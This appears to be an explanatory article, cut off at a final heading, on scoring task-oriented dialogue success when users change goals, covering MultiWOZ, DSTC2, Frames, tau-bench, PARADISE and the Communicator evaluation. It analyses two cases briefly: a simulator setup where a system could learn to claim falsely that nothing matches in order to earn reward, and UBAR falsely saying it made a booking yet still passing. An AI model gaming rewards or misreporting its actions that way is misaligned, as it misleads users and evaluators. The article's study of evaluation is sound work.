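# Scoring conversation success when the user's goal changes partway through

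## What is a user's goal in a dialogue, and how can it change?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person do something specific through conversation, such as finding a restaurant, reserving a train ticket or checking an appointment. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, distinguish these systems from chatbots for open-ended social talk, which have no task to finish and are usually designed for long conversations. Task-oriented systems are meant to give users what they came for in a short conversation, so evaluators measure whether the task succeeded and how many turns or minutes it took. Assistants that run on large language models now do the same sort of work, plus coding, database queries and writing, and their testers also have to determine whether the task succeeded.

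The natural way to score a conversation is to check whether it met the user's goal. If the goal stays the same throughout, it is clear which goal to use. But users may learn that what they asked for is unavailable, remember that a fifth guest is coming, or see a draft and realise that they wanted something else. The scorer then has several goals to choose from, and the same conversation can pass against one and fail against another.

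### What a goal consists of

Much of the field uses a definition from spoken-dialogue research at Cambridge. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues write a goal as a pair, G = (C, R), where C holds the constraints on what the user is looking for and R holds the requests for information the user wants back. In their example, the user wants a central bar that serves beer, and requests its name, address and phone number. Each named detail is a slot, which takes a value (area = central). Deriu and colleagues apply the same split to scoring, checking whether the system found the right kind of venue and whether it returned everything the user asked about. Since an assistant can now also act for the user, R may also hold actions, such as making a booking. Recent papers on language models mostly write "intent" where the older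 literature wrote "goal".

An evaluator has to know the user's goal to score a conversation, and the easy way to know it in a laboratory is to assign it. Researchers give each recruited user a scenario, which is a written task to carry out. Schatzmann and colleagues collected 160 dialogues from 40 people this way, with tasks such as getting the address of a cheap Chinese restaurant in the west of a fictitious town. They counted a dialogue as successful if the system recommended a venue that met every constraint in the assigned task, and 145 of the 160 passed. Every task had a solution, so no participant had to give up a constraint because the database held no match. The goal a participant pursues can still differ from the assigned one. Deriu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that laboratory users tend to forget parts of their assigned task and then misjudge whether it succeeded.

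The other way to know the goal is to replace the person with a user simulator, a program that plays the user so that developers can test or train a system automatically. The Cambridge group built theirs because training a dialogue strategy typically took on the order of 10,000 dialogues, while a recorded collection typically held about 1,000. Their simulator draws a random goal from the database, turns each constraint into a statement and each request into a question, and puts them on a stack with a goodbye at the bottom. On every turn, the simulated user takes one or more items off the top of the stack, and the system's replies can add new ones. During training, the system received 20 points for completing the task and lost one for every turn, so the developers' definition of success also shaped the system's behavior.

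In their sample dialogue about the bar, the user asks for a bar serving beer, and the system confirms a wine bar and asks for a price range. The simulated user says no, beer. Beer was in the goal from the start, so the user is correcting the system's error, even though the reply sounds like a change of mind. The user then asks for something cheap. Price was not among the three original constraints, so this request does expand the goal, and the user made it because the system asked.

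In the original design, the simulated user could respond to each system reply by adding a constraint, changing an existing one to a different value (including "don't care"), or leaving the goal alone. The choice could depend on simple conditions, such as the system reporting that nothing matched. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, a follow-up paper by Schatzmann, Thomson and Young, reduced this to two fixed rules. If the system supplies information that the user requested, and nothing else in the reply violates a constraint, the simulator fills in that request. If the system asks about a slot, the simulator adds a constraint for it. Under these rules, the simulated user can add constraints but can't change or remove them. Deriu and colleagues describe the goal in agenda-based simulation as fixed throughout the interaction, which overlooks the value changes that the original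 design permitted.

### Opening request, final goal or goal sequence

When a user's goal can change during a conversation, an evaluator could score success against the opening request (the goal at the start), the final goal (the goal at the end), or the goal sequence (every goal the user held, in order). Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed the notation in *When Users Change Their Minds* for only one of these standards, but it fits all three. It represents a goal as a set of short statements, with an initial state G₀, a series of edits E = (e₁, …, e_K) and a final state G∗. Applying the edits to G₀ one at a time gives the whole sequence.

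Scoring against the user's initial goal, G₀, lets the evaluator set the goal before the dialogue starts and use the same one for every system under test. It also prevents an assistant from raising its score by talking the user into an easier goal. But it penalizes an assistant for following a sensible change of plan.

Scoring against G∗ gives credit for adapting to the user's changes, but it ignores everything that happened before the last change, including why the user made it. Recent language-model benchmarks tend to use this approach. Zhang and colleagues grade against G∗. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts web-browsing agents partway through a task and defines success by the user's intent after the last update.

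The goal sequence preserves the most information but requires the most work. The evaluator must know the goal in force at each turn, which is the goal that stands after all accepted changes. Someone must also decide what counts as serving a goal that lasted two turns, and how to combine several outcomes into one number.

If the user never changes anything, G₀ and G∗ are identical and the standards agree. They also agree when a change makes no practical difference, as when a user stops insisting on a cheap restaurant after the assistant has already found a suitable cheap one. Benchmark designers screen out such cases. Zhang and colleagues keep a withdrawn constraint in their test set only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, and Zou and colleagues require every interruption to be necessary for reaching the right answer. This screening makes the tests more discriminating, but it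 also means they cannot show how often the choice of standard matters in ordinary conversation.

### Reveals, revisions and switches

The most explicit notation for individual changes comes from Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, who convert existing single-question benchmarks into conversations whose simulated user changes course. They write the user's intent at turn t as

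Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

where fₜ is the function, or task, that the user wants done (finding a restaurant, say), and Cₜ is the set of arguments of that function, which are slots with their values. Cₜʳᵉᵛ is the part of Cₜ that the user has revealed so far. The last element, yₜ, is the answer that would be right at that turn: a number for a mathematics problem, a set of tests for a programming task. Constraints in the Cambridge notation correspond to Cₜ, while what the user wants back is spread between fₜ and yₜ. Since there is a yₜ for every turn, one could reward the assistant at every turn, and Tack and colleagues write down such a reward. They compute it only at the last turn, where the source benchmark supplies a verified answer.

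In a reveal, the user states a detail that was already part of the goal. The function and arguments stay the same (fₜ = fₜ₋₁ and Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁), and only the revealed part of the arguments grows (Cₜ₋₁ʳᵉᵛ ⊆ Cₜʳᵉᵛ). In their example, a user asks for a good restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan. The user was vegan all along, so the assistant learns more about the goal, but the goal and the right answer don't change.

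This is true only if "opening request" means the user's goal at the start, not the wording of the first message. An evaluator who reads the first message literally would mark an assistant as successful if it booked a steakhouse in New York.

A revision changes a detail but keeps the task. The function and the number of revealed arguments stay the same, but at least one value differs from before (cᵢ,ₜ ≠ cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ for some slot i), as when the user changes New York to Brooklyn. This changes Cₜ itself, and with it the right answer, so the New York version becomes a superseded goal. In a switch, the user moves to a different task (fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁), although values can carry over. For example, a user who goes from finding a restaurant to booking a table does not expect to repeat the city.

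Whether a change of goal counts as a revision or a switch depends on what the designer puts into the function and what into the arguments. For database questions, Tack and colleagues put the filter conditions (which customers, which district) in the arguments and the form of the result in the function. Under this scheme, a user who first wants a list of customers and then wants only the count has switched tasks, though most people would probably say the user had adjusted the same question. An evaluator who scores each task separately would count two tasks under the scheme but one revised task under the everyday description.

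A revision can also record either a corrected mistake or a compromise. Zou and colleagues define it as a user first giving a mistaken query and then fixing the error, and the scripted users of Tack and colleagues introduce revisions with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that". A user who misspoke never wanted the first value, but one who settles for a more expensive restaurant because the cheap ones are full did want a cheap one, and may still. In both cases, the notation shows only one value replacing another. Holding an assistant to the opening request is plainly unreasonable after a slip, but there is some case for it when the cheap restaurants were full.

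### Additions, retractions, abandonment and discovery

Some changes do not fit that notation. Zhang and colleagues use three edits on the set of statements that make up a goal:

- Add(g) puts a new statement in: Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g) takes one out: Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ \ {g}.
- Replace(g, g′) does both at once: Gₜ₊₁ = (Gₜ \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Replace corresponds to a revision. Add is harder to classify, because "I am vegan" could be a reveal, which leaves the goal unchanged, or an addition, which enlarges it. It is a reveal if the user already had the detail in mind, but a transcript seldom shows whether they did. The designer of a simulated user can decide this in advance. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by defining addition to cover both a user who began with an incomplete query and one who introduces supplementary requirements.

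A retraction withdraws a detail but keeps the task, as when a user no longer needs the restaurant to be vegan. The revision formula of Tack and colleagues cannot represent this because it holds the number of revealed arguments constant. The Cambridge simulator handles retractions with its "don't care" value, which keeps the slot but allows any value to fill it.

Abandonment goes further than retraction because the user drops an entire goal before it is achieved. The set notation represents both the same way, since Delete applies equally to "vegan" and to "book a taxi". The difference matters for scoring because a retraction still leaves a task that the assistant can complete or fail to complete, while an abandonment may leave none.

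In discovery, the user has not yet formed the goal that the evaluator wants to measure. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft too neutral. The assistant asks what tone they would like, but they can't say. A second draft is too emotional and a third too distant, and the person realises only after several more turns that they want something restrained but still revealing. If this were a reveal, the person would already have known what tone they wanted and could have answered the assistant's question.

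Kim and colleagues model the goal as a set that only grows, I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T. At each turn, the user also has refinements that they would recognise but have not yet formed. A refinement joins the goal when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. In the simulator, a series of near misses can also add one. Refinements form a tree, so a user who starts with a poem about an animal may discover that they want a pet, and only then that they want a cat. Until they discover a refinement, they can ask only for the vaguer thing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by leaving out users who discover a preference and later reverse it.

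Whether the opening request or the final goal is the more lenient standard depends on how the goal changes. When the user only adds to the goal, any result that meets the final goal also meets the opening request, so the opening request is more lenient. For example, almost any competent animal poem satisfies "a poem about an animal". When the user retracts a detail, the final goal is more lenient, at least where the details are filters on an acceptable result, as in a restaurant search, and not parts of a question with one exact answer. When the user revises a detail, such as changing a booking from four people to five, a result that meets one version of the goal must fail the other. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in web tasks where agents never received the user's update but were still judged against the final goal. With most of the models tested, these agents almost never succeeded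 when the update was a revision. They did noticeably better when it was a retraction.

A user can also suggest a change and then reject it, which leaves the current goal unchanged. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "active intent" for the requirements that remain after such exchanges.

### The restaurant example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four at a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre on Friday at 19:00. The assistant replies that no cheap restaurant has a table available, and the user accepts a moderate price. The user then increases the party size to five. The user also asks for a taxi but decides against it after hearing the fare. The assistant books a table for five at a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the centre on Friday at 19:00.

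The opening request has six slots: food, price, area, day, time and party size. The user states all six at once, so the conversation contains no reveal. If the user had left out the party size and said "four" only when asked, that would have been a reveal, and the goal would have been the same six slots throughout. The table below follows the goal through the conversation and compares each version with the booking the assistant eventually made.

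| What happens | Kind of change | Goal in force afterwards | How the booking compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| User makes the opening request | None | Italian, cheap, centre, Friday, 19:00, four people | 4 of 6 slots |
| No cheap table is free; user accepts a moderate price | Revision | Italian, moderate, centre, Friday, 19:00, four people | 5 of 6 slots |
| User raises the party to five | Revision | Italian, moderate, centre, Friday, 19:00, five people | 6 of 6 slots |
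| User asks for a taxi | Added task | The same table, plus a taxi | 6 of 6 slots, but no taxi |
| User hears the fare and drops the taxi | Abandonment | The table alone | 6 of 6 slots |

In the notation of Tack and colleagues, the two revisions are straightforward because f remains "book a table" while one value in C changes, first price and then party size. The taxi request fits poorly because the notation allows only one function per turn. The request therefore counts as a switch from booking a table to booking a taxi, although the user still wants the table. Dropping the taxi can then only appear as a second switch, back to the table. The edits of Zhang and colleagues represent this more naturally, as Add(taxi) followed by Delete(taxi). These edits cancel out and leave G∗ as it was before anyone mentioned a taxi, so an evaluator who looks only at the final goal would not learn that the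 user had asked for one.

The booking differs from the opening request in price and party size. It matches four of the six slots, so it fails under an all-or-nothing score, which counts a conversation as successful only if every part of every goal was achieved. No assistant could have done better on price, because no cheap table was available that Friday night, so scoring against the opening request penalises every system for something it could not control. The assistant could have matched the original party size by booking for four, but the fifth guest would then have had no seat.

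Against the final goal the booking is perfect, six slots out of six.

Scoring the conversation against the full sequence of goals requires the evaluator to decide how to count goals the user replaced or abandoned, which the sequence doesn't specify. The evaluator could fail the assistant for not finding a cheap table, or credit it for truthfully reporting that there was none. The taxi is harder to score. Nobody booked it, which could count as an unmet goal, but the assistant quoted the fare the user needed to decide against the ride, so the evaluator could also count it as a small success or leave it out. The conversation fails if every goal must end in a completed booking, and passes if the evaluator leaves out replaced and abandoned goals, which amounts to scoring only the final goal.

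## How do dialogue corpora script goal changes, and which goal do they score?

Recruited users follow a written scenario, so researchers who want goal changes in their data usually have to write them into the scenario. They typically make the first request impossible and give the user a second choice. They then know the final goal before the conversation starts and can score against it as they would score a conversation without a change.

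### The second choice in a MultiWOZ scenario

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) presents 10,438 written conversations in which crowd workers played a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. This method is called Wizard of Oz because a person does the machine's job. The clerk searched a database of Cambridge venues and trains. Each conversation could cover up to five of seven domains, such as hotels, restaurants and taxis.

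A program wrote each scenario by drawing slots and values at random. To encourage goal changes, it sometimes chose initial constraints that no database entry matched. Once the clerk reported this, the tourist switched to the alternative values in the scenario. In Budzianowski and colleagues' example, the tourist needs a four-star hotel in the centre and then a moderately priced restaurant in the same area serving Australasian food. If there is no such restaurant, the tourist should ask for British food. The tourist must then book a table for 18:30 and get the reference number.

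In the released task files, each domain of a goal has separate fields for the values meant to fail and the values that replace them. The restaurant part of this scenario fits into these fields as follows.

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| fail_info | Search values that should find nothing | Australasian food |
| info | Search values the user ends up with | British food, moderate price, centre |
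| fail_book | Booking details the clerk should refuse | None |
| book | Booking details the user ends up with | 18:30, with the day and party size taken from the hotel booking |
| reqt | Information the user must ask for | None beyond the booking reference |

Failed bookings work the same way. A tourist might ask for three nights, hear that the hotel can't do it, and take two.

Whether this is a change of mind is debatable, because a worker who has read the line about British food already knows the second choice when asking for the first. One could also describe the scenario as a single fixed goal with a ranked preference, though the clerk sees a revision either way.

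### Inform and Success

Developers mostly compare systems on MultiWOZ by their Inform and Success rates, which Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) describe in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*. A conversation counts towards the Inform rate if, in every domain of the goal, the last venue or train the system offered satisfies the goal's constraints. It counts towards the Success rate if the system also supplied everything the user was supposed to request. Commonly used scoring code checks only requests for phone numbers, addresses, postcodes, booking references and identifiers.

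Both rates use the final goal. The scoring code released with the corpus takes its constraints from the info field and never reads fail_info or fail_book. It also counts only the last offer, so a system that ends up offering the British restaurant passes even if it mishandled the Australasian request or made an unsuitable suggestion before the change.

Changes to booking details barely affect the score. Inform compares constraints with database entries, and a hotel's entry doesn't include the length of a guest's stay. Success requires a reference number, which a system can give even if it books the wrong number of nights. In the earlier restaurant example, these rules would register the change from a cheap restaurant to a moderate one, since price is a search constraint, but not the fifth guest. A separate scoring script published by the GitHub user truthless checks most booked venues against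 the goal's constraints but counts any booked taxi as a match, so a system could ignore a passenger's change of destination without lowering its score.

### A recorded user cannot react

The standard MultiWOZ evaluation uses recorded conversations between a human tourist and a human clerk. The system under test reads a conversation up to a certain point and writes the next reply. The evaluator sets that reply aside, and the system continues from what the clerk actually wrote. So the tourist gives up on Australasian food because the clerk found none, even if the system had just offered to book a table at an Australasian restaurant.

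A system can still fail by missing the revision. Replies in this evaluation contain placeholders instead of real names. When a reply includes the placeholder for a venue name, the scoring code searches the database using the dialogue state, which is the system's own record of the user's constraints, and treats the results as the offer. If the dialogue state still specifies Australasian food, the search finds nothing. Nekvinda and Dušek's version of the code accepts an offer only if the search finds something and every result fits the goal. However, six of the 13 systems they compared receive the correct dialogue state from the corpus annotations, so those systems don't have to detect the revision themselves.

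Other developers used more lenient scoring code. Some ignored all other constraints once the state contained a venue name, and some accepted any overlap between the offered venues and the acceptable ones. For a system called DAMD, the strict rules gave an Inform rate of 57.9% and a lenient version gave 73.7%, while DAMD's developers had reported 76.3%. Nekvinda and Dušek attribute the gap to poor tracking of the user's constraints, which the lenient rules hide. Missed revisions are one form of poor tracking, so the choice of scoring code can matter as much as the choice of goal. Under the strict rules, even the human clerks' replies reach only 93.7% on Inform and 90.9% on Success, although Budzianowski and colleagues had restricted the test set to fully successful conversations.

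Refused bookings cause a further problem because the refusals came from instructions to the crowd workers, and the database has no information about availability. Some developers give their systems the recorded outcome of each booking during evaluation. Others don't, and their systems accept or refuse bookings more or less at random.

Nekvinda and Dušek discuss one conversation that also contains an unscripted change. The user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, tells the clerk to book it, and asks for the address. When the clerk asks for a day, a time and a party size, the user replies that there is no need to book after all. A system called UBAR, generating its own reply in place of the clerk's questions, says it has made the booking, although nobody has given a time. The conversation still passes on both rates because the goal in the file requires only a cheap Chinese restaurant, its address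 and its postcode, all of which UBAR supplied.

### Turn-by-turn scores: DSTC2

Another line of research scores how well a program follows the user's goal as it changes. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a competition, usually called DSTC2, based on recorded calls to automated restaurant guides for Cambridge. Unlike in the first challenge, callers' goals could change during the call. The written tasks could include a second choice of cuisine in case the first was unavailable, much as MultiWOZ scenarios later did.

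Competitors in DSTC2 submitted trackers, which read the conversation so far and output an estimate of the constraints the caller currently wants. At each turn, the organisers compared this estimate with what the caller had said up to then, and a newer value for a slot replaced the older one. If a caller asked for Italian food and later switched to Chinese, Italian was the right answer before the change and Chinese was the right answer after it. DSTC2 therefore scores trackers against the caller's current goal, limited to the details the caller has revealed.

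Dialogue state trackers are usually scored by joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right. High accuracy doesn't guarantee successful conversations, because the result also depends on what the system does with the tracker's output. When Budzianowski and colleagues gave their baseline system the correct dialogue state at every turn, it reached an Inform rate of about 71% and a Success rate of about 61%.

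Averaging over turns also penalizes a missed goal change less the later it comes. Suppose a conversation has ten user turns and the user changes the party size at the ninth. A tracker that keeps the old party size is right on eight of the ten turns and scores 80%. If the change came at the second turn, the same tracker would score 10%, even though the final booking would be equally wrong in both cases.

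### Late reversals added to MultiWOZ

In *Oh My Mistake!*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested trackers on late changes they call turnbacks, in which a user reopens a matter that had seemed settled. Their claim that users in existing benchmarks never change their minds is too strong for MultiWOZ, whose scenarios contain scripted second choices. But those changes follow a failed search or booking, while the user is still discussing the venue.

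A program added the reversals. After the last turn of each MultiWOZ conversation, it picked a slot from the dialogue state, drew a different value from the list of possible values, and put both into a stock sentence. In one conversation, a taxi passenger tells the system that there is nothing else and thanks it, and the program then adds, "Wait, it might be better to change taxi leave at to 15:00."

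In the four variants, the user could change one slot once, change it and then change it back, change it twice to two new values, or change two different slots one after the other. In the taxi conversation, the passenger moves the departure time from 11:45 to 15:00 and then picks a new destination. A tracker trained on ordinary MultiWOZ data updated the destination but kept the old time.

The table gives joint goal accuracy, in percent, for the simplest variant. The last column shows the best result after Kim and colleagues added reversals to some or all of the training conversations. CoCo is a method for generating extra training dialogues.

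| Tracker | Original test set | One reversal added to every test conversation | Same test, after training with reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-DST | 54.47 | 49.84 | 52.32 |
| TRADE | 49.55 | 44.05 | 46.36 |
| TRADE with CoCo | 50.21 | 44.49 | 46.73 |
| SUMBT | 46.99 | 42.72 | 46.04 |

A drop of four to six points is large given how little of the test had changed. MultiWOZ conversations average about 13 turns, counting both speakers, so the extra exchange makes up about an eighth of what the evaluator scores. If Transformer-DST did as well as before on the original turns, then by a rough estimate it got fewer than one in five of the added turns right. This estimate overstates the effect of the reversal itself, because the dialogue state has the most slots filled by the end of a conversation, and a tracker can fail a late turn because of an earlier mistake in another slot.

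Trackers did relatively well when users changed a value and then changed it back. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't show better tracking, because a tracker that ignored both changes would still end with the correct value. Any score based only on the final state has the same weakness.

Training with reversals improved accuracy in every variant, by an average of 1.83 points for one change to one slot and 4.90 points for changes to two slots. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark data is at fault, not the design of the trackers, but their results only partly support this. The training sentences were worded differently from the test sentences but followed the same pattern, always naming the domain, the slot and the new value. The trackers may have learned to recognise an announcement of that form, which is easier than following a user who says "actually, could we make it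 later?" Also, none of the trackers fully regained its original accuracy.

These tests also can't show whether a conversation succeeded. The program drew the new values at random without checking whether a suitable venue or train existed, and the system's side of the added exchange was a stock reply such as "Completed," even though nobody had rebooked the taxi.

### Keeping old versions: Frames

MultiWOZ and DSTC2 treat an earlier value as obsolete once the user gives a new one. This works badly for someone planning a holiday, who may ask about one city, look at flights to another, and then go back to the first. El Asri, Schulz and colleagues built *Frames* (2017) around such comparisons. Its 1,369 conversations about travel packages cover 61 slots, compared with 24 in MultiWOZ and eight in DSTC2.

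*Frames* keeps each version of the user's goal in its own record, called a frame. Annotators open a new frame when the user changes a value that was already set, and they mark which frame each later remark refers to. If the user says "let's take the first one", an earlier goal becomes current again with all its dates and prices intact. A tracker for this corpus has to work out which frame the user means as well as what is in it.

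*Frames* therefore has the fullest record of the goal sequence among these corpora, but it has no rule for turning that record into a success score. At the end of a conversation, the user rated how cooperative the wizard had been, and the wizard, after seeing the user's scenario, judged whether the user had accomplished the task. That judgment is one person's reading of the scenario. Some scenarios gave the user a fallback, such as a larger budget, and a wizard could reasonably count a trip booked on the larger budget as a success, so in practice the wizard's judgment probably comes closest to scoring the final goal.

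### Relaxing a constraint in simulation

Unlike a recording, a user simulator can respond to the system under test. Schatzmann and colleagues' agenda-based simulator lets the simulated user give up a constraint during the conversation, without a second choice written in advance. For example, a simulated user who wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and requests its name and phone number, could give up one of the three constraints when the system replies that nothing matches.

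The simulator first updates the constraints, using probabilities that the developers set by hand for each kind of change. For example, it might react to the failed search by changing the price from "cheap" to "don't care".

The simulator then updates the requests by comparing the system's reply with the new constraints. The reply contained no venue, so the name and phone number stay blank. The simulator also adds a response to the top of the user's agenda, such as a statement that price doesn't matter, which the user can say on the next turn. If the system then offers a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the centre, the offer satisfies the relaxed constraints and the simulator fills in the name.

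Schatzmann and colleagues write the goal update as a product of two probabilities:

P(G″ | aₘ, G′) = P(R″ | aₘ, R′, C″) · P(C″ | aₘ, R′, C′)

Here aₘ is the system's reply, a single prime marks the goal before the update, and a double prime marks the goal after it. The new requests R″ depend on the new constraints C″ and not on the old constraints C′. From the update on, the simulated user judges every offer by the current goal.

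This makes the final goal depend on the system. Two systems that start with the same simulated user can finish with different goals, whereas in the MultiWOZ scenario above, the user ends up asking for British food whichever system is tested. The simulator also reacts to the system's claim that nothing matches, whether or not the claim is true. If developers reward a system for meeting the relaxed goal, it could learn to claim falsely that nothing matches. Schatzmann and colleagues do not specify which version of the constraints an offer had to meet for the system to receive the training reward. Their later simulator, with its two fixed rules, can't be exploited this way because its user never gives up a constraint.

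### Conditional instructions in tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written tau-bench, combines a responsive user with a final goal fixed in advance. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, following written instructions that the agent under test can't see. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow the company's policy.

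Many of the instructions are conditional. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and also exchange a thermostat. If no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting is available, the customer will take one without a backlight. Another task opens with the same request, but if that keyboard is unavailable, the customer would rather keep the old one and exchange only the thermostat. The two tasks therefore require different final database states, and the agent can find out which one is correct only by telling the customer the keyboard is unavailable and listening to the answer.

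For each task, the designers list the actions a correct agent would take. The scoring program runs these actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. Some tasks also require particular information in the agent's replies. A run passes only if it meets all of the task's requirements, and the stricter measure pass^k requires the agent to pass all k repeated runs. An agent would not improve its score by falsely telling the customer that a product was unavailable, because the customer's concession would not change the expected database.

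Each tau-bench task has one expected final state, but the customer's requests can change during the conversation. In another retail task, the customer asks to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. When the agent asks for confirmation, the customer wants to exchange only the lamp. When asked again, the customer drops both exchanges and decides to return the bottle. Later papers often describe benchmarks of this kind as static, which is accurate about the scoring but less accurate about the customers. *AgentChangeBench*, for example, presents its scripted goal shifts as an answer to benchmarks that mainly test fixed objectives.

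The company's policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing an order, so an agent that follows the policy will trigger both goal changes. An agent that skips confirmation will exchange two items and fail, even though it did what the customer first asked for.

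## What happens when success is judged against the opening request?

Unlike tau-bench, some well-known evaluations of telephone dialogue systems would have passed an agent that did only what the customer first asked. Their scenarios described a single trip or restaurant with no second choice, and the evaluators checked whether the caller got exactly that. They were scoring against the opening request, or at least against their own written version of it, which the caller may have misread or partly forgotten before the call began.

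### PARADISE and the scenario key

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) sets out a detailed version of this method. Earlier evaluators often compared a system's replies with a list of reference answers, which tied the score to one way of running the conversation. To compare systems that reach the same result by different routes, *PARADISE* scores only the information the caller and the system have to exchange. It represents this information as an attribute-value matrix, a list of slots with the values each can take. Its simplified train timetable example has four slots: departure city and arrival city (Milano, Roma, Torino or Trento), part of the day (morning or evening) and departure time (6 am, 8 am, 6 pm or 8 pm). The caller supplies the first three and the system supplies the departure time.

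Every scenario has a key that gives the correct value for each slot. If the scenario asks for an evening train from Torino to Milano, the key is Torino, Milano, evening and 8 pm. In one sample conversation, the system mishears Torino as Trento, confirms each detail separately, and takes 23 utterances to reach the 8 pm train. Another system also mishears the city but confirms details in passing and takes ten utterances. Both conversations end with the four values in the key, so both count as fully successful. PARADISE counts the corrected mistakes only as costs, which it combines with task success in a weighted performance score.

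To score a system over many conversations, the evaluator builds a confusion matrix, a table with the values from the keys in its columns and the values from the conversations in its rows. Matches fall on the diagonal. Walker and colleagues give hypothetical results for two train systems, A and B, with 100 conversations each. Each conversation has four slots, so each system has 400 values, of which 318 match the key for A and 236 for B. The observed agreement, P(A), is therefore 0.795 for A and 0.59 for B.

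Some of these matches could be luck, especially for a slot with only two possible values. Walker and colleagues correct for this with the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(E) is the agreement one would expect by chance. Kappa is 1 when every value matches and 0 when the agreement is no better than chance. To estimate P(E), the evaluator takes each value's share of all the entries in the keys, squares it, and adds up the squares. "Evening", for example, fills 50 of the 400 places and contributes (50/400)², or about 0.016. All 14 values together give 0.079. The two systems then score:

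- System A: κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
- System B: κ = (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is meant to allow comparisons between systems that do different tasks, but it depends on how the evaluator groups the slots. Walker and colleagues point out that putting every slot in one matrix makes chance agreement look smaller and so inflates kappa. For the departure city alone, chance agreement is 0.265 and system A's kappa is 0.70.

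### A change of mind looks like a recognition error

Walker and colleagues interpret every off-diagonal count as a misunderstanding that nobody corrected. That is correct only if callers stick to their scenarios. Suppose a caller whose key specifies the evening decides during the call to travel in the morning instead, and the system finds the 8 am train. Two of the four values now differ from the key. A system that misheard "evening" as "morning" and offered the same train would produce the same two mismatches.

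If ten of 100 callers change their minds in this way, twenty values no longer match, even for a system that makes no mistakes. P(A) is then 380/400, or 0.95, and kappa falls from 1 to 0.946. A system that misheard ten callers would get the same score.

Scoring against the opening request can change how systems rank, because some respond better than others when callers change their minds. A second system might ignore the ten requests and keep offering the evening train. If the evaluator reads the values off the train finally offered, this system could score a perfect 1 and rank above the system that did what its callers wanted. The ranking would stay the same if callers changed their minds equally often with every system and every system responded equally well, since all the scores would then fall by about the same amount.

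Walker and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation: their measure can't give extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one. They suggest that an evaluator could replace kappa with a success measure designed for the domain. An evaluator could use the same freedom to score against a different goal.

### Exact and any completion in the Communicator evaluation

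The problem came up with real callers in June 2000, during an evaluation of nine travel-planning systems for Communicator, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The US standards institute NIST recruited the callers. The plan was for 72 people to call each system once, with assigned trips for the first seven calls and trips of their own choosing for the last two. One assigned trip was a round trip from Phoenix to Seoul on American Airlines, leaving on Wednesday 11 October and returning on Sunday, with no hotel or rental car. Callers were given no alternative if the flight was unavailable or the system couldn't understand the request.

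Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001) analysed 662 of these conversations in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Some callers had completed a trip other than the one on their sheet, so annotators at AT&T sorted the calls by hand into three groups: exact scenario completion, where the caller completed the assigned trip; any scenario completion, where the caller completed some other trip; and no completion.

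The annotators kept the other trips separate from the successes, although there was a good argument for combining them. If a caller simply failed to correct the system after a misunderstanding, the system had done the best it could with the information it received. But the transcripts suggested that some callers had settled for another trip as what Walker, Passonneau and Boland call "a rational reaction" to repeated recognition errors. Suppose a caller asks for the same city four times, is misheard each time, and finally books a flight to somewhere the system can recognise. Counting that booking as a success would credit the system for a change of plan that its own errors caused.

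BBN Technologies, one of the participating developers, published the split for its own system. Stallard's *Evaluation Results for the Talk'n'Travel System* gives these figures for 78 sessions.

| Measure of success | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Caller completed the assigned trip | 70.5% |
| Caller completed a different trip | 11.5% |
| Caller completed either | 82.0% |
| Caller reported completing the task | 80.5% |

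Counting callers who completed a different trip from the one they first requested raises Talk'n'Travel's success rate by 11.5 percentage points, to a figure close to the rate callers reported themselves. This suggests that most of these callers considered the call a success, though the totals don't show whether they were the ones who reported it as one. Talk'n'Travel had the highest self-reported completion rate of the nine systems, whose average was 62.0%. Systems with more recognition errors may well have had more callers who settled for another trip, so the choice of standard could affect their success rates more.

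Stallard also reviewed the 23 sessions in which the caller did not complete the assigned trip. In four, the caller had given the system different details from those in the scenario or had left some out. If all four callers had changed their plans deliberately and received what they asked for, counting their sessions as successes would raise the rate from 70.5% to about 75.6%. The most common cause of failure, in nine sessions, was a city missing from the system's vocabulary. Some callers repeated the name many times without success. A developer could fix these cases by adding the missing cities. But if an evaluator accepted any completed trip, a caller who gave up and chose another destination would count as a success, and the evaluator would have less reason to notice the missing city.

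Exact completion also predicted how satisfied callers were. In a statistical model that explained 37% of the differences in satisfaction, Walker, Passonneau and Boland found that completion had a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for word recognition accuracy and −0.15 for the length of the call. This does not settle whether a different trip should count as a success, because their completion measure covers all three groups and the result could come mainly from low satisfaction among callers who completed nothing.

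### Callers and annotators disagree most when recognition is poor

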